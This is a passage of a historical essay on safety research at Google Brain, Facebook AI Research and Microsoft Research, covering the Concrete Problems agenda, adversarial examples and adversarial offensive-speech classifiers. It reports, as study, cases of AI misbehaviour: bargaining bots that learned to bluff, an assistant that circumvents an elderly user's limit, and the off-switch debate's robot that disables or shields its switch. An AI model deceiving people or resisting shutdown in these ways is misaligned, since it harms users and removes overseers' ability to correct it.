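The third problem is *scalable oversight*. The robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep cellphones, and it could get every case right by asking the people in the office about each object. Amodei told Conn that constant questions might destroy the system's economic value, and that the robot might need a proxy that is easier to obtain and predicts whether a person is happy. The reward predictor in the 2017 experiment on human preferences, which Christiano and Amodei both worked on, is such a proxy. The problem that led to RLHF therefore already appears in the Brain paper.

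*Safe exploration* concerns the harm a system can do while it is still learning. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Amodei's real-world example was a robot helicopter that learns to fly by trial and error, because a bad crash would end its learning.

The last problem is *robustness to distributional shift*, meaning good behavior in conditions unlike those of the training. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use the same harsh chemicals in an office. If $p_0(x)$ is how often situation $x$ came up in training and $p^*(x)$ is how often it comes up in the new place, one standard correction gives each training example the weight

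$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

If 2% of the training examples showed carpet and half the office has carpet, each carpet example counts 25 times. The robot's designers can use these weights to estimate how well it will do in the office, but the estimate is very unreliable because it depends heavily on a few examples. If the training included no carpet, weighting cannot help. The method also assumes that the right response to a situation is the same in both places, but the right treatment for a stain on concrete could ruin an office floor. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that designers cannot test this assumption with the data they have, so the robot could fail unexpectedly.

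They therefore wanted systems that could at least recognize when they were likely to perform badly. For example, they proposed training a speech recognizer on a standard dataset and testing whether it could judge its own accuracy on noisy or accented speech. Google sold phones and software that depended on speech recognition, so its product managers would also have had reason to want this ability. According to Vanian's *Google Artificial Intelligence Whiz Describes Our Sci-Fi Future* (2016), Brain had created more than 1,000 deep learning projects by November 2016, and these had improved many of Google's products.

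The demand explanation therefore fits this paper better than it fits DeepMind's early research on off switches, but it doesn't fit all of the paper. Google had no office robots that might blind themselves to earn reward, and the authors expected the problems to become more important as AI became more capable and independent. They also believed that current products and future AI mostly needed the same safety research. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (July 2017) summarized Amodei's opinion that the most valuable safety research also has substantial value for solving current problems. If Amodei was right, we can't infer much from the topics people chose about whether they were thinking of AGI or of next year's products.

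### How Google presented the paper

Google announced the paper on its research blog on 22 June 2016. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that AI would probably be overwhelmingly useful and beneficial. He complained that most earlier discussion of safety had been hypothetical and speculative, and described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Google thus publicly presented the paper as concerned with future AI as well as current harms.

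"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" avoided superintelligence almost completely. Amodei and colleagues wrote that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking such extreme scenarios. Judging from his interviews, Amodei seems to have sincerely held this view about method, which also suited a company whose executives disliked talk of an apocalypse. Ng had said that there was nothing productive to work on, but the paper listed five problems that researchers could work on.

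The tactic worked. Amodei told Conn that the reaction had been more positive than he expected, and that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had said these were the right people asking the right questions. The press was friendly too. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) presented the paper, along with DeepMind's work on off switches published two weeks earlier, as a sign that Google was taking safety more seriously. A company that cared only about its reputation would gladly have given three researchers' time for this reception.

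Colleagues seem to have been supportive or indifferent. Amodei said that nobody had told him the subject was a waste of time. Some researchers thought it was somebody else's job, which he didn't mind as long as enough people in the field worked on it. In the paper, he and his co-authors thanked the Brain team for a supportive environment and for encouraging them to publish. Neither his account nor the acknowledgment is ideal evidence, since Amodei was still hoping to collaborate with Google in August 2016 and acknowledgments are polite by convention. But Google posted the paper on its own blog, which it is unlikely to have done if managers had objected.

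### Amodei and Olah move to OpenAI

By the time of that interview, Amodei had left for OpenAI. He planned to follow the agenda with experiments on real systems and to keep working with Google on it. The best-known of those experiments, on human preferences, involved Google's money, but the partner was DeepMind, not Brain. Amodei also said several people had approached him since his move because they wanted to work on safety.

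Olah stayed at Brain until 2018 and then joined OpenAI as well. Christiano and Schulman also worked there, so OpenAI, whose co-chairs had publicly expressed fears about AGI, employed at least four of the paper's six authors. In 2021 Olah and Amodei were among the founders of Anthropic.

This pattern fits the explanation that founders' beliefs affect where safety researchers settle, but the four people knew each other, so their similar choices are not independent evidence. OpenAI was also new, well funded and exciting, and it attracted people from Brain who had other interests. Ian Goodfellow, who worked on how to fool neural networks, left Brain for OpenAI in 2016 and came back in 2017. Amodei did not say in his August interview why he had moved.

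### Fooling neural networks and looking inside them

Brain kept working on some of the five problems after Amodei left, usually without the word "safety". Its research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a system fail, was older than the agenda. In 2014 Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, all then at Google, explained how to make them cheaply. Think of a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an image $x$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker changes every number by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, always in the direction that raises the score, the total change is

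$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

With 150,000 numbers, an average weight of 0.01 and changes of 0.007, the score rises by about 10, although a person would see no difference. Large neural networks behave enough like this simple classifier for the attack to work on them. In the paper's famous example, a network was 58% confident that a picture showed a panda, but after an invisible change it was 99% confident that it showed a gibbon.

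In late 2017 Mané, Tom Brown and three colleagues at Brain designed a printed sticker that could be placed next to a banana to make a classifier report a toaster. The following year Brown and others at Brain announced a contest to build a classifier that would never confidently mistake a bird for a bicycle. Attackers could choose any picture, as long as people could agree on what it showed. Christiano, then at OpenAI, helped design the contest.

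A group from Google and DeepMind studied distributional shift in 2019. They trained classifiers, blurred or otherwise corrupted the test images by increasing amounts, and found that the classifiers' confidence often didn't fall along with their accuracy. A popular method of correcting confidence worked well on clean images but poorly on corrupted ones, where averaging the answers of several separately trained networks worked best. The experiment was similar to one on speech that Amodei and his colleagues had proposed.

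Olah's own research was on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. At Brain he helped develop feature visualization, which starts with an image of random noise and changes it step by step so that one chosen part of the network responds more and more strongly. The finished image gives a clue to what that part detects, such as fur or car wheels. Olah and Shan Carter, another member of the team, also launched Distill, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning (Google Research, *The Google Brain Team’s Approach to Research*, 2017).

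Another Brain researcher, Been Kim, led work on a method for testing whether a network relies on a concept that people would recognize. For example, to test whether a network uses stripes to identify zebras, a researcher collects striped pictures and random ones, finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them, and measures how often a small push in that direction raises the zebra score. Kim and her colleagues also tried the method on a network that graded diabetic eye disease.

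This research could one day help people control more capable AI. It could equally help Google sell reliable software in 2018, and most of the researchers involved described their work as contributing to understanding, security or reliability.

### The Ethical AI team

Google also had a team working on the harms of its current systems. Margaret Mitchell founded the Ethical AI team in 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined in 2018 to lead it with her. They promoted model cards, short reports that tell users what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Giannandrea took this sort of harm seriously. MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots—Bias Is the Real AI Danger* noted that he had good reason to, since Google was selling machine-learning tools to businesses with less expertise, which could make it easier for bias to slip in.

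The team shows that Google could set up a named group when it thought a problem was real, but that its interest didn't guarantee the researchers much independence. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on large language models or take the Google employees' names off it. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", criticized the models' energy use, the bias in their training text and the way their fluent output can mislead people. Gebru said she would set a date to leave if Google didn't meet certain conditions. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Dean, by then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper hadn't met the company's standards for publication. Google fired Mitchell the following February.

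In 2016, Brain encouraged Amodei and Olah to publish a paper about hypothetical robots, whereas Gebru's paper dealt with a kind of model that Google already used in its search engine. Research freedom may have been easier to grant when the dangers were hypothetical, but two episodes under different managers can't establish a rule.

### Whether Brain had an AGI safety team

Brain had named staff with continuing programs, and it had research on controlling future AI, but the two rarely came together.

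| Work at Brain | Named staff and a continuing program? | Mainly about future, more capable AI? |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* and its Brain authors | No; Amodei left within months | Yes |
| Adversarial examples and distributional shift | Yes | No; mostly tests of current classifiers |
| Interpretability | Yes | Unclear |
| Ethical AI team | Yes | No |

The best argument that Brain had a safety team is Olah's work. He was joint first author on the agenda, stayed at Brain for about two more years, worked with regular collaborators, and did research that safety teams elsewhere later treated as central. People would readily count the same work as a safety team's if someone had done it at DeepMind under the name "safety". Brain's robustness research supports the argument slightly, since it addressed a problem listed in the agenda.

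But Google never announced a group or a leader to carry out the agenda, and Brain's interpretability publications mostly presented the work as a way to understand and check neural networks in general. When Gigaom asked Dean in 2017 about his work, he described healthcare, computer hardware and systems that learn how to learn. He did not mention safety, but he was listing his own projects, so the omission is only weak evidence. Google may also have thought DeepMind's work on the subject was enough. On balance, Brain had AGI safety research but no AGI safety team, though this is a close call.

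Coded as having no safety team, Brain fits the explanation based on founders' beliefs and counts against the idea that expecting AI products was enough to create a team. Google had more AI products than almost any other company and good reason to expect more, yet it left safety research to staff who chose to pursue it. If Olah's group counts as a team, Brain is instead evidence against the explanation based on founders' beliefs, because a safety team then worked for about two years in a lab whose leaders didn't fear AGI.

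## Facebook AI Research: a lab led by a critic of AGI risk

Facebook AI Research (FAIR) is an easier case to judge than Google Brain. Its first director, Yann LeCun, was a professor at New York University who had helped invent the type of neural network that made computers good at recognizing images. He wanted to build machines with human-level intelligence, and he thought it was silly to think they might take over. If wanting to build such machines were enough to make a lab study how to control them, FAIR should have had a safety team by about 2016, when DeepMind and OpenAI were hiring theirs.

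### FAIR's plan for a general-purpose machine

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, FAIR researchers Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) described how general-purpose intelligent machines might be developed. They complained that computer scientists had spent decades on narrow problems and neglected this larger goal. They wanted a machine that could learn new concepts through conversation about as quickly as a person with the same starting knowledge. Eventually, it should be able to tell a newcomer which approach to curing cancer was most promising and where to begin. They thanked LeCun, among other colleagues, for discussions.

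Their plan was to train the machine in a simulated world resembling an old text adventure game. A scripted Teacher sets tasks, the Learner types commands, and a scripted Environment reports what happens. At first the Learner earns a reward just for repeating strings of characters. Later it must issue commands that have the right effect, such as turning to get around a barrier. Later still, it is rewarded only for finishing a whole task, such as finding an apple and bringing it home. After mastering this world, it would move on to human users and the Internet.

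The CommAI project turned part of this plan into software. *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) opens by calling general AI "an attainable goal", citing a review article by LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The platform sends the learner one bit at a time and receives one bit back, so the learner has to discover even the alphabet for itself. In the simplest tasks, the environment describes a pattern in basic English and asks whether a string of letters fits it. For the description "HL and RM and BT", the string RMBTBTHLHLBT is correct because it is made up only of those three pairs and uses all of them. A person could work this out in a minute, but Baroni and colleagues guessed that no existing method could master the tasks without an astronomical number of training examples.

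CommAI was a long way from AGI, but outsiders took its purpose seriously. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) discussed the *Roadmap* as one possible route to a general form of AI, but found that it lacked concrete suggestions on some critical elements. A 2020 survey of AGI projects included CommAI. The lab's ambition also lasted. In an account of its first five years, quoted in the blog post *FAIR turns five* (2018), the lab said that much of its research concerned fundamental questions about reasoning, prediction and planning. According to an undated report by AIPT, an entertainment site, LeCun told a panel that designing an intelligent machine was one of the biggest scientific problems of our times. In 2022 he published a long position paper on how machines might learn and plan as efficiently as people and animals do.

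The *Roadmap* has one paragraph about danger. Mikolov and colleagues accepted that people might use intelligent machines for dubious purposes, as they might use airplanes or rockets. But they thought science fiction films had skewed the public's view of AI, and that discussing whether AI would be friendly was "at this moment premature". They expected basic intelligent machines to need years, if not decades, to become competitive with people, leaving enough time to discuss any existential threat.

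A safety researcher would have found plenty to discuss in the plan itself. In the Learner's "adulthood", people could stop giving it rewards because by then it would have acquired motives of its own, such as curiosity. The *Roadmap* treats this as a sign of success and does not discuss how anyone would check which motives it had acquired. Its main example of a finished machine is an assistant to Alice, an elderly woman whose son has told it to make sure she exercises for an hour a day. Alice agrees to no more than 15 minutes of light exercise. The assistant finds her a 15-minute yoga video, and when she goes out for groceries it suggests a shop that is 45 minutes' walk there and back, which brings her total to exactly an hour. Alice is grateful in the example, but the machine has got around her limit to meet a target her son set. Mikolov and colleagues present this only as an illustration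 of how useful the machine would be.

### Why LeCun was not afraid

LeCun's case rests on the claim that machines would have human drives only if people built them in. By 2017 he had told the BBC that robots would not act like the ones in *The Terminator* or *Ex Machina*, because nobody would build them with drives such as hunger, reproduction or self-preservation. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the argument at more length in September 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. LeCun was by then Facebook's chief AI scientist, according to his Scientific American author page, *Yann LeCun*.

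Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. By this definition, intelligence helps achieve a goal but does not determine what the goal is. Animals want to survive because natural selection favored the ones that did. Intelligence also helped individuals among our ancestors dominate others, so people assume that an intelligent machine would want to dominate too. Zador and LeCun cite other intelligent animals as counterexamples. Female orangutans live mostly alone and do not seek dominance, and female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. AI has not gone through natural selection, so it would have a survival instinct only if somebody built one in.

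They were more concerned about other risks from AI than about an accidental takeover. They expected armies to use it as a weapon, worried about unemployment and inequality, and accepted that there could be dangers nobody had thought of yet. Even if robots fought a third world war, they wrote, people would still be in command and solely to blame.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine would crave power as some people do, but it does little to answer Legg or Altman. The machine in Altman's 2015 essay was indifferent to people, and such a machine needs no instincts to be dangerous. LeCun had to address that version of the concern when he posted the article on Facebook.

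### The argument about the coffee robot

A commenter named Elliot Olds pointed out that power and survival are useful for almost any goal, so a capable machine would seek them even if no one had built in a drive to do so. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, then gave a very simple example. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of the thread.

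Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the human. He didn't write out the sums, but they are short. Let the reward for delivering the coffee be 1, and let $p$ be the chance that the human switches the robot off first. If nothing else can go wrong, the robot expects

$$1 - p \ \text{ if it leaves the human alone}, \qquad 1 \ \text{ if it presses the button.}$$

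Pressing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. The robot feels no hatred and has no survival instinct. Russell said in a magazine interview that LeCun quoted in the thread that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

LeCun said he understood this perfectly well but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He argued that a competent designer would add a term to the objective. In the example above, a penalty $c$ for harming the human changes the value of pressing the button to $1-c$, and the robot leaves the human alone if $c$ is bigger than $p$. If the designers had missed something, they could add new terms later, as societies do with laws and parents do with children. LeCun also argued that the robot would stop caring about its survival once it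 had delivered the coffee, that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would always win, given similar computing power. He compared worrying about AI without safeguards to worrying about cars without brakes, since he saw no reason anyone would leave out the brakes.

Zador doubted that killing people would be the robot's best plan, and suggested that a sufficiently powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He had accidentally shown the difficulty with this approach. A robot that does this harms nobody, so it avoids the penalty $c$ and can still expect the full reward of 1. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could switch off. A penalty for force fields would be easy to add once someone had thought of them. Richard Mallah, another participant,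 said there were too many such caveats to put into an objective one by one.

LeCun then offered Facebook as an example of how correction works. The company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and about two years earlier it had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his own point. LeCun had said one would have to be stupid to give a machine the wrong objective, and Facebook's designers had done so with a system that reached billions of people for hours a day. LeCun found this unremarkable because the company had taken measures against the bad side effects when they appeared.

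By this stage they agreed on a good deal. LeCun accepted that people must be able to change a system's objective, because nobody can predict everything a fixed one will lead to. He suspected they still disagreed about how likely anyone was to accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton for their work on deep learning, thought the reason might be that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. Bengio also raised a worry, which LeCun never really answered, that more powerful systems would do more damage before anyone could react. He argued that humanity had always had time to fix bad incentives because the people and organizations following them were fairly weak.

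Russell's example proves less than he sometimes claimed. It shows that disabling a human is the best plan for one particular objective in one particular situation, but not how common such objectives are among those that engineers might actually choose. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a later critique, found confusion on both sides and suggested that they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan. LeCun's weak point was timing, because he relied on people noticing and correcting a bad objective, and a machine with a reason to protect its off switch may also have a reason to prevent the correction.

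LeCun's comments about research were probably the part of the thread most relevant to why FAIR had no safety team. He argued that no existing AI was autonomous in the sense that mattered, since engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then did their task without pursuing anything. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". He did address control in the same thread, saying that autonomous systems would need a partly trainable objective so that their handlers could teach them to behave. His 2022 position paper proposed a design with both a fixed part and a trainable one. He treated safety as something the designers would handle when they got to it.

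### Zuckerberg's remarks

Mark Zuckerberg had reached a similar conclusion by 2017. During a Facebook Live session on 23 July, a viewer asked him about Elon Musk's fear of AI. Zuckerberg replied that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he found really negative and "pretty irresponsible" (The Next Web, 2017). He also predicted that AI would improve people's lives in many ways over the next five to ten years (Axios, 2017). Two days later Musk wrote on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited" (Fortune, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence Again*, 2017).

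In these quotations Zuckerberg talks about benefits and doesn't explain how people would control a very capable machine. Still, he and LeCun both had power over hiring, and both had publicly dismissed the danger well before 2020. No other lab compared here has such a clear record of skepticism from both company and lab leaders.

### Research on safer chatbots

FAIR did publish research with "safety" in the title, but it concerned chatbots that insult people or agree with appalling remarks. Users had already taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to produce offensive messages, and Microsoft had shut it down. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) aimed to build a classifier that could recognize offensive messages even when people were trying to get past it.

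The researchers began with a neural network classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then paid online workers to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier would pass as safe. A message counted as offensive if it would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that had fooled it, then had workers attack it again. They did this three times and collected 1,000 messages in each round. Workers could score up to five points by beating the system, and their average fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

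For comparison, the researchers trained other classifiers on offensive messages from workers who had no system to beat. They measured every classifier by its F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged messages that really are offensive and $R$ is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%.

| What the classifier learned from | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages written to fool a classifier |
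|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Wikipedia and ordinary offensive messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Wikipedia and messages that fooled it | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The zero arises because the researchers kept only messages that the original classifier had misclassified. The main result is the gain from 41.8 to 67.6. However, the hardened classifier was also more prone to false alarms. About 29% of the Wikipedia comments it flagged were harmless, compared with about 15% for the original.

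The attackers also changed how they wrote. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with only 1.2% of those from the third round. Workers turned to negation, figures of speech and insults that require general knowledge to understand. Their average score rose again, to 2.89, when Dinan and colleagues let them continue a conversation rather than write a single message. For example, "reading the menu doesnt count" is harmless on its own but insulting as a reply to someone who says she loves to read. A classifier that took the earlier conversation into account scored 66.4 on such messages, against 59.0 for the same kind of classifier without the context.

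A year later, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) applied the idea to the chatbot's own replies, comparing two ways of making a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot safer. In the two-stage version, a separate classifier checks the conversation and substitutes a stock reply, such as "Hey do you want to talk about something else?", when it detects unsafe content. In the "baked-in" version, the training examples teach the chatbot to change the subject, so it needs no separate filter. The test conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot. Both methods deflected some of the provocations, but the two-stage system still failed on others. One of its failures was the reply "Yes, I do," which was offensive only because of the question before it. The 2019 attackers had exploited the same dependence on context.

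This was good research with a useful method, and AI companies now routinely pay people to attack their models before release. A safety team could have used the same cycle of attacking a model and fixing it to look for deception or disobedience, but FAIR's researchers used it to find rudeness, a problem chatbots already had. So the program is responsible-AI work, even though it had named staff and continued for years.

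FAIR also came across behavior closer to what AGI safety researchers worry about. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at the lab trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. Some of the bots learned, without being programmed to, to feign interest in an item that had no value to them so that they could concede it later. Only six months earlier, OpenAI had used its circling boat to argue for safety research, but FAIR presented the bluffing bots as progress in negotiation.

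### The Responsible AI team

Facebook could set up a team quickly when an executive wanted one. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. *He got Facebook hooked on AI* (Hao, 2021) describes Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI at the company, apologizing to a conference audience a few days later. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, then asked him to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. Hao calls the instruction "a little vague" (article reproduced in U.S. House of Representatives, 2021). The team named itself the Society and AI Lab, and in 2020 it merged with a data privacy team to form Responsible AI.

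In a March 2021 post, Facebook (2021) said it had created Responsible AI "several years ago", presumably counting from the earlier group. The team's fairness specialists advised product groups across the company on how to define and measure fairness. When Quiñonero left that June, The Org listed his responsibilities as fairness and inclusiveness, robustness, privacy, transparency and accountability. He had come to the job from the commercial side of the company, where he built the team that applied machine learning to Facebook's products.

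Robustness is the only item on that list that might have led to research on more capable AI, but Facebook's descriptions of the work focus on other subjects. When it introduced its five pillars of Responsible AI, Facebook (2021) wrote about systems that ranked posts and looked for hate speech and misinformation. Facebook's *Teaching fairness to machines* called fairness one of the most important fields of AI and praised the team's work on privacy. For 2022, Meta (2023) reported new datasets, less biased ad delivery, more control for users over what they saw and more openness about its models. The company broke up the team in 2023 (ITPro, *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*).

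Facebook's *Responsible innovation*, a separate framework with ten dimensions, lists safety alongside privacy, voice and well-being, but the term there refers to the safety of people who use Facebook's products. A search of the company's publications for "safety" would find a great deal of work that a reader could easily mistake for research on AGI risk.

This fits the demand explanation, since the team began after a scandal frightened users and politicians, and it worked on products Facebook already had.

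### How sure one can be that FAIR had no AGI safety team

FAIR seems to have had no safety team. This is hard to prove, but a team that hires and publishes usually leaves evidence in several places. FAIR's most ambitious papers on general AI propose no program of research on control, and one of them calls the subject premature. Facebook's accounts of its responsible-AI work, written partly to impress critics, mention no such research either. In a long public argument in 2019, LeCun insisted that engineers would build in safeguards. The simplest way to support this would have been to name the people at his lab who were working on them, but he talked about changes to the News Feed instead.

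Team pages and job advertisements from those years are a stronger test than papers, because a company can't easily recruit for a group without describing it. One archived advertisement for researchers on the control of future AI would overturn the conclusion. Without one, it seems about 90% likely that FAIR had no named AGI safety team between 2013 and 2022. It is much less certain that nobody there worked on the subject, because any of the lab's hundreds of researchers could have written a paper or two.

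If FAIR had no such team, that is evidence against the idea that a lab will study how to control AGI simply because it intends to build it. The evidence would be stronger if FAIR had put more effort into building AGI. The CommAI paper had seven authors, one of whom had already moved to DeepMind, and most of FAIR worked on vision, language and other ordinary problems. The lack of such a team would also be evidence against the idea that expecting to sell AI products is enough to make a lab do this work, since Facebook depended on AI and plainly expected to depend on it more.

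### Did LeCun's opinion keep a safety team out?

There is no public record of LeCun refusing a request for a safety team at FAIR. Such disputes tend to become public, as one did when Timnit Gebru left Google, and researchers worried about AI risk have readily criticized LeCun. The simpler explanation is that nobody at Facebook asked for a safety team.

The history of the Responsible AI team makes this plausible. Schroepfer asked for that team after a scandal, but AGI could not cause a scandal before it existed, so a request for an AGI safety team had to come from someone who was already worried, and neither Zuckerberg nor LeCun was. FAIR gave its staff wide freedom to choose topics, so researchers could also have started safety work on their own, as Amodei and Olah did at Brain. But the FAIR researchers who wrote about general AI dismissed safety in a paragraph.

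LeCun may still have influenced who joined FAIR. In 2016 a young scientist who feared AGI could apply to DeepMind, where Legg shared the fear, or to OpenAI, where Amodei was building a group. LeCun, FAIR's director, was telling journalists that the fear was nonsense. Few such people would have chosen FAIR, so LeCun would never have had to turn down a proposal for safety work. This seems the most likely way for his opinion to have mattered, but it is also the hardest to document, because it would take testimony from people who decided not to apply.

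In January 2018, LeCun gave up the daily running of Facebook's AI research to become chief AI scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti took charge. No AGI safety team followed, which suggests that LeCun was not the only obstacle. The evidence is weak, though, because Pesenti was also a skeptic. In 2020 he wrote on Twitter that there was no such thing as AGI and that Musk had no idea what he was talking about.

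LeCun did not reject safety research on principle. He had signed the same January 2015 open letter as DeepMind's founders, and he told Russell that designing good objectives was hard. But he denied that anyone could usefully design safeguards for AGI before it existed. Legg had seen the same chicken-and-egg problem, yet DeepMind went on to hire safety researchers. Part of the difference was how soon each lab expected human-level AI. Legg gave even odds of it by 2028, while the *Roadmap* said there were years or decades in which to talk about threats. A lab director who thought AGI was harmless would regard a safety team as a waste of salaries, as would one who thought it was forty years away, and FAIR's record does not show which of these opinions mattered more.

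## Microsoft Research: a leader who studied long-term risk and expected control to hold

Before DeepMind existed, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research organized a formal study of whether people might lose control of AI. For years afterward he asked other scientists to research the question, while predicting that people would keep control. He took the danger more seriously than LeCun, who thought such research was premature, but was far less alarmed than Legg, who thought human extinction was a real possibility.

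He also had the power to hire. By 2015 he ran Microsoft's main research lab in Redmond, Washington, and in 2017 he took over all the company's research centers outside Asia, according to a profile in Quartz. If a lab leader's serious interest in AGI risk were enough to produce a safety team, Microsoft should have had one.

### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, Horvitz commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, who later helped start Google Brain, and Oren Etzioni, who later praised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. After months of email and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists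 had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes.

One of the panel's three groups considered loss of control. Its members read earlier writing about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design more intelligent computers, which then do the same. According to the interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panelists were generally skeptical that this would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Some also wanted clearer definitions of the different versions of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely each was.

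But the group also wanted scientists to tell the public that these radical outcomes were unlikely, and to turn attention back to short-term problems. This reassurance was odd, because the group was also asking for the research that would establish how big the danger was.

Horvitz and Selman compared their meeting with the one in 1975 to explain why they felt no urgency. The biologists had just learned to modify genetic material and had recently halted some experiments. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and many AI researchers found the pace disappointing. That was a fair description in 2009, about three years before deep learning transformed image recognition.

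The other two groups discussed nearer-term problems: privacy, machines that could explain their reasoning, who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm, and malicious software that might one day study its victims at length before attacking. The panelists thought it wise to start work on this last problem before any criminal had built such software, so they were willing to prepare for a danger that did not exist yet if they could see how it might come about.

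Selman, who had co-chaired the meeting, later told Quartz that it "led to this new field called AI safety". That claim is too strong, because Legg had already finished his thesis and the Singularity Institute had been worrying about superhuman AI for years. The panel probably did more to make the subject respectable among mainstream computer scientists than to start the field.

### The One Hundred Year Study

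Horvitz thought a single panel could not settle these questions, so in early 2014 he proposed a century-long study to Stanford University. Stanford accepted that June. A standing committee would recruit a new group of experts every five years to assess how AI was affecting society. Horvitz put his own money into the study.

Horvitz listed 18 topics in *Reflections and Framing* (2014), his memo on the study's scope. Two of them are close to the work of an AGI safety team. Under "safety and autonomy" he asked how engineers could verify that a system would behave safely in situations nobody had foreseen, and whether the system could recognize when it knew too little to act, and then ask a person for help. Under "loss of control" he asked whether the feared outcomes were possible, how they could come about and what research would make them less likely. He thought studies would help, either by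 showing that these outcomes were infeasible or by guiding efforts to prevent them.

He considered some of the 18 topics more pressing than others. Hospitals and schools were slow to adopt AI that already worked, and he expected the harm from this delay to keep outweighing the concerns some people had about AI's influence.

The first report from Horvitz's study came out in 2016 and dealt with urban life in 2030. GeekWire summarized its 28,000 words as a prediction of disrupted jobs and no robot uprising for at least fifteen years. Legg, a founder of DeepMind, had given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, so his expectations for the same period were very different from those of the study's experts.

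### Horvitz and Bill Gates

In a January 2015 video recorded after he won an AAAI prize, Horvitz acknowledged that people worried about losing control of some kinds of intelligence, but said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He reasoned that people would be "very proactive" in how they put AI to use. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* contrasted his view with those of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Horvitz also said that his lab now devoted over a quarter of its attention and resources to AI.

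He had co-written an essay that month with Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of AAAI. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* quoted its line that doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction than to science fact. That line sounds like LeCun, but the essay also said that nobody should let AI control potentially dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that it would behave safely.

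Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave a different opinion on 28 January, when a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates replied that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well, and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Elon Musk and said he did not understand why some people weren't concerned. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* has the full answer.

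The Week's *Bill Gates* said Gates's view contradicted the one Horvitz had expressed a few days earlier. In April, Horvitz said on the radio program Science Friday that reporters had over-interpreted a few words. He said that he and Gates had recently discussed the subject at length and agreed that it needed attention and that "we shouldn't just march ahead in a carefree manner". Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, also quotes him as saying that he was still largely optimistic.

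Horvitz was probably right that they agreed about whether to study the problem, but they may have disagreed about how likely it was, which he did not mention. He also had reason to play down any dispute, because he was describing a private conversation with his employer's founder.

### Why Horvitz was optimistic

Horvitz explained his position best in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, which he and Dietterich published in October 2015. They judged the risk of losing control of machine intelligence "to be very small and far in the future", but wrote that computer scientists must continue to investigate it.

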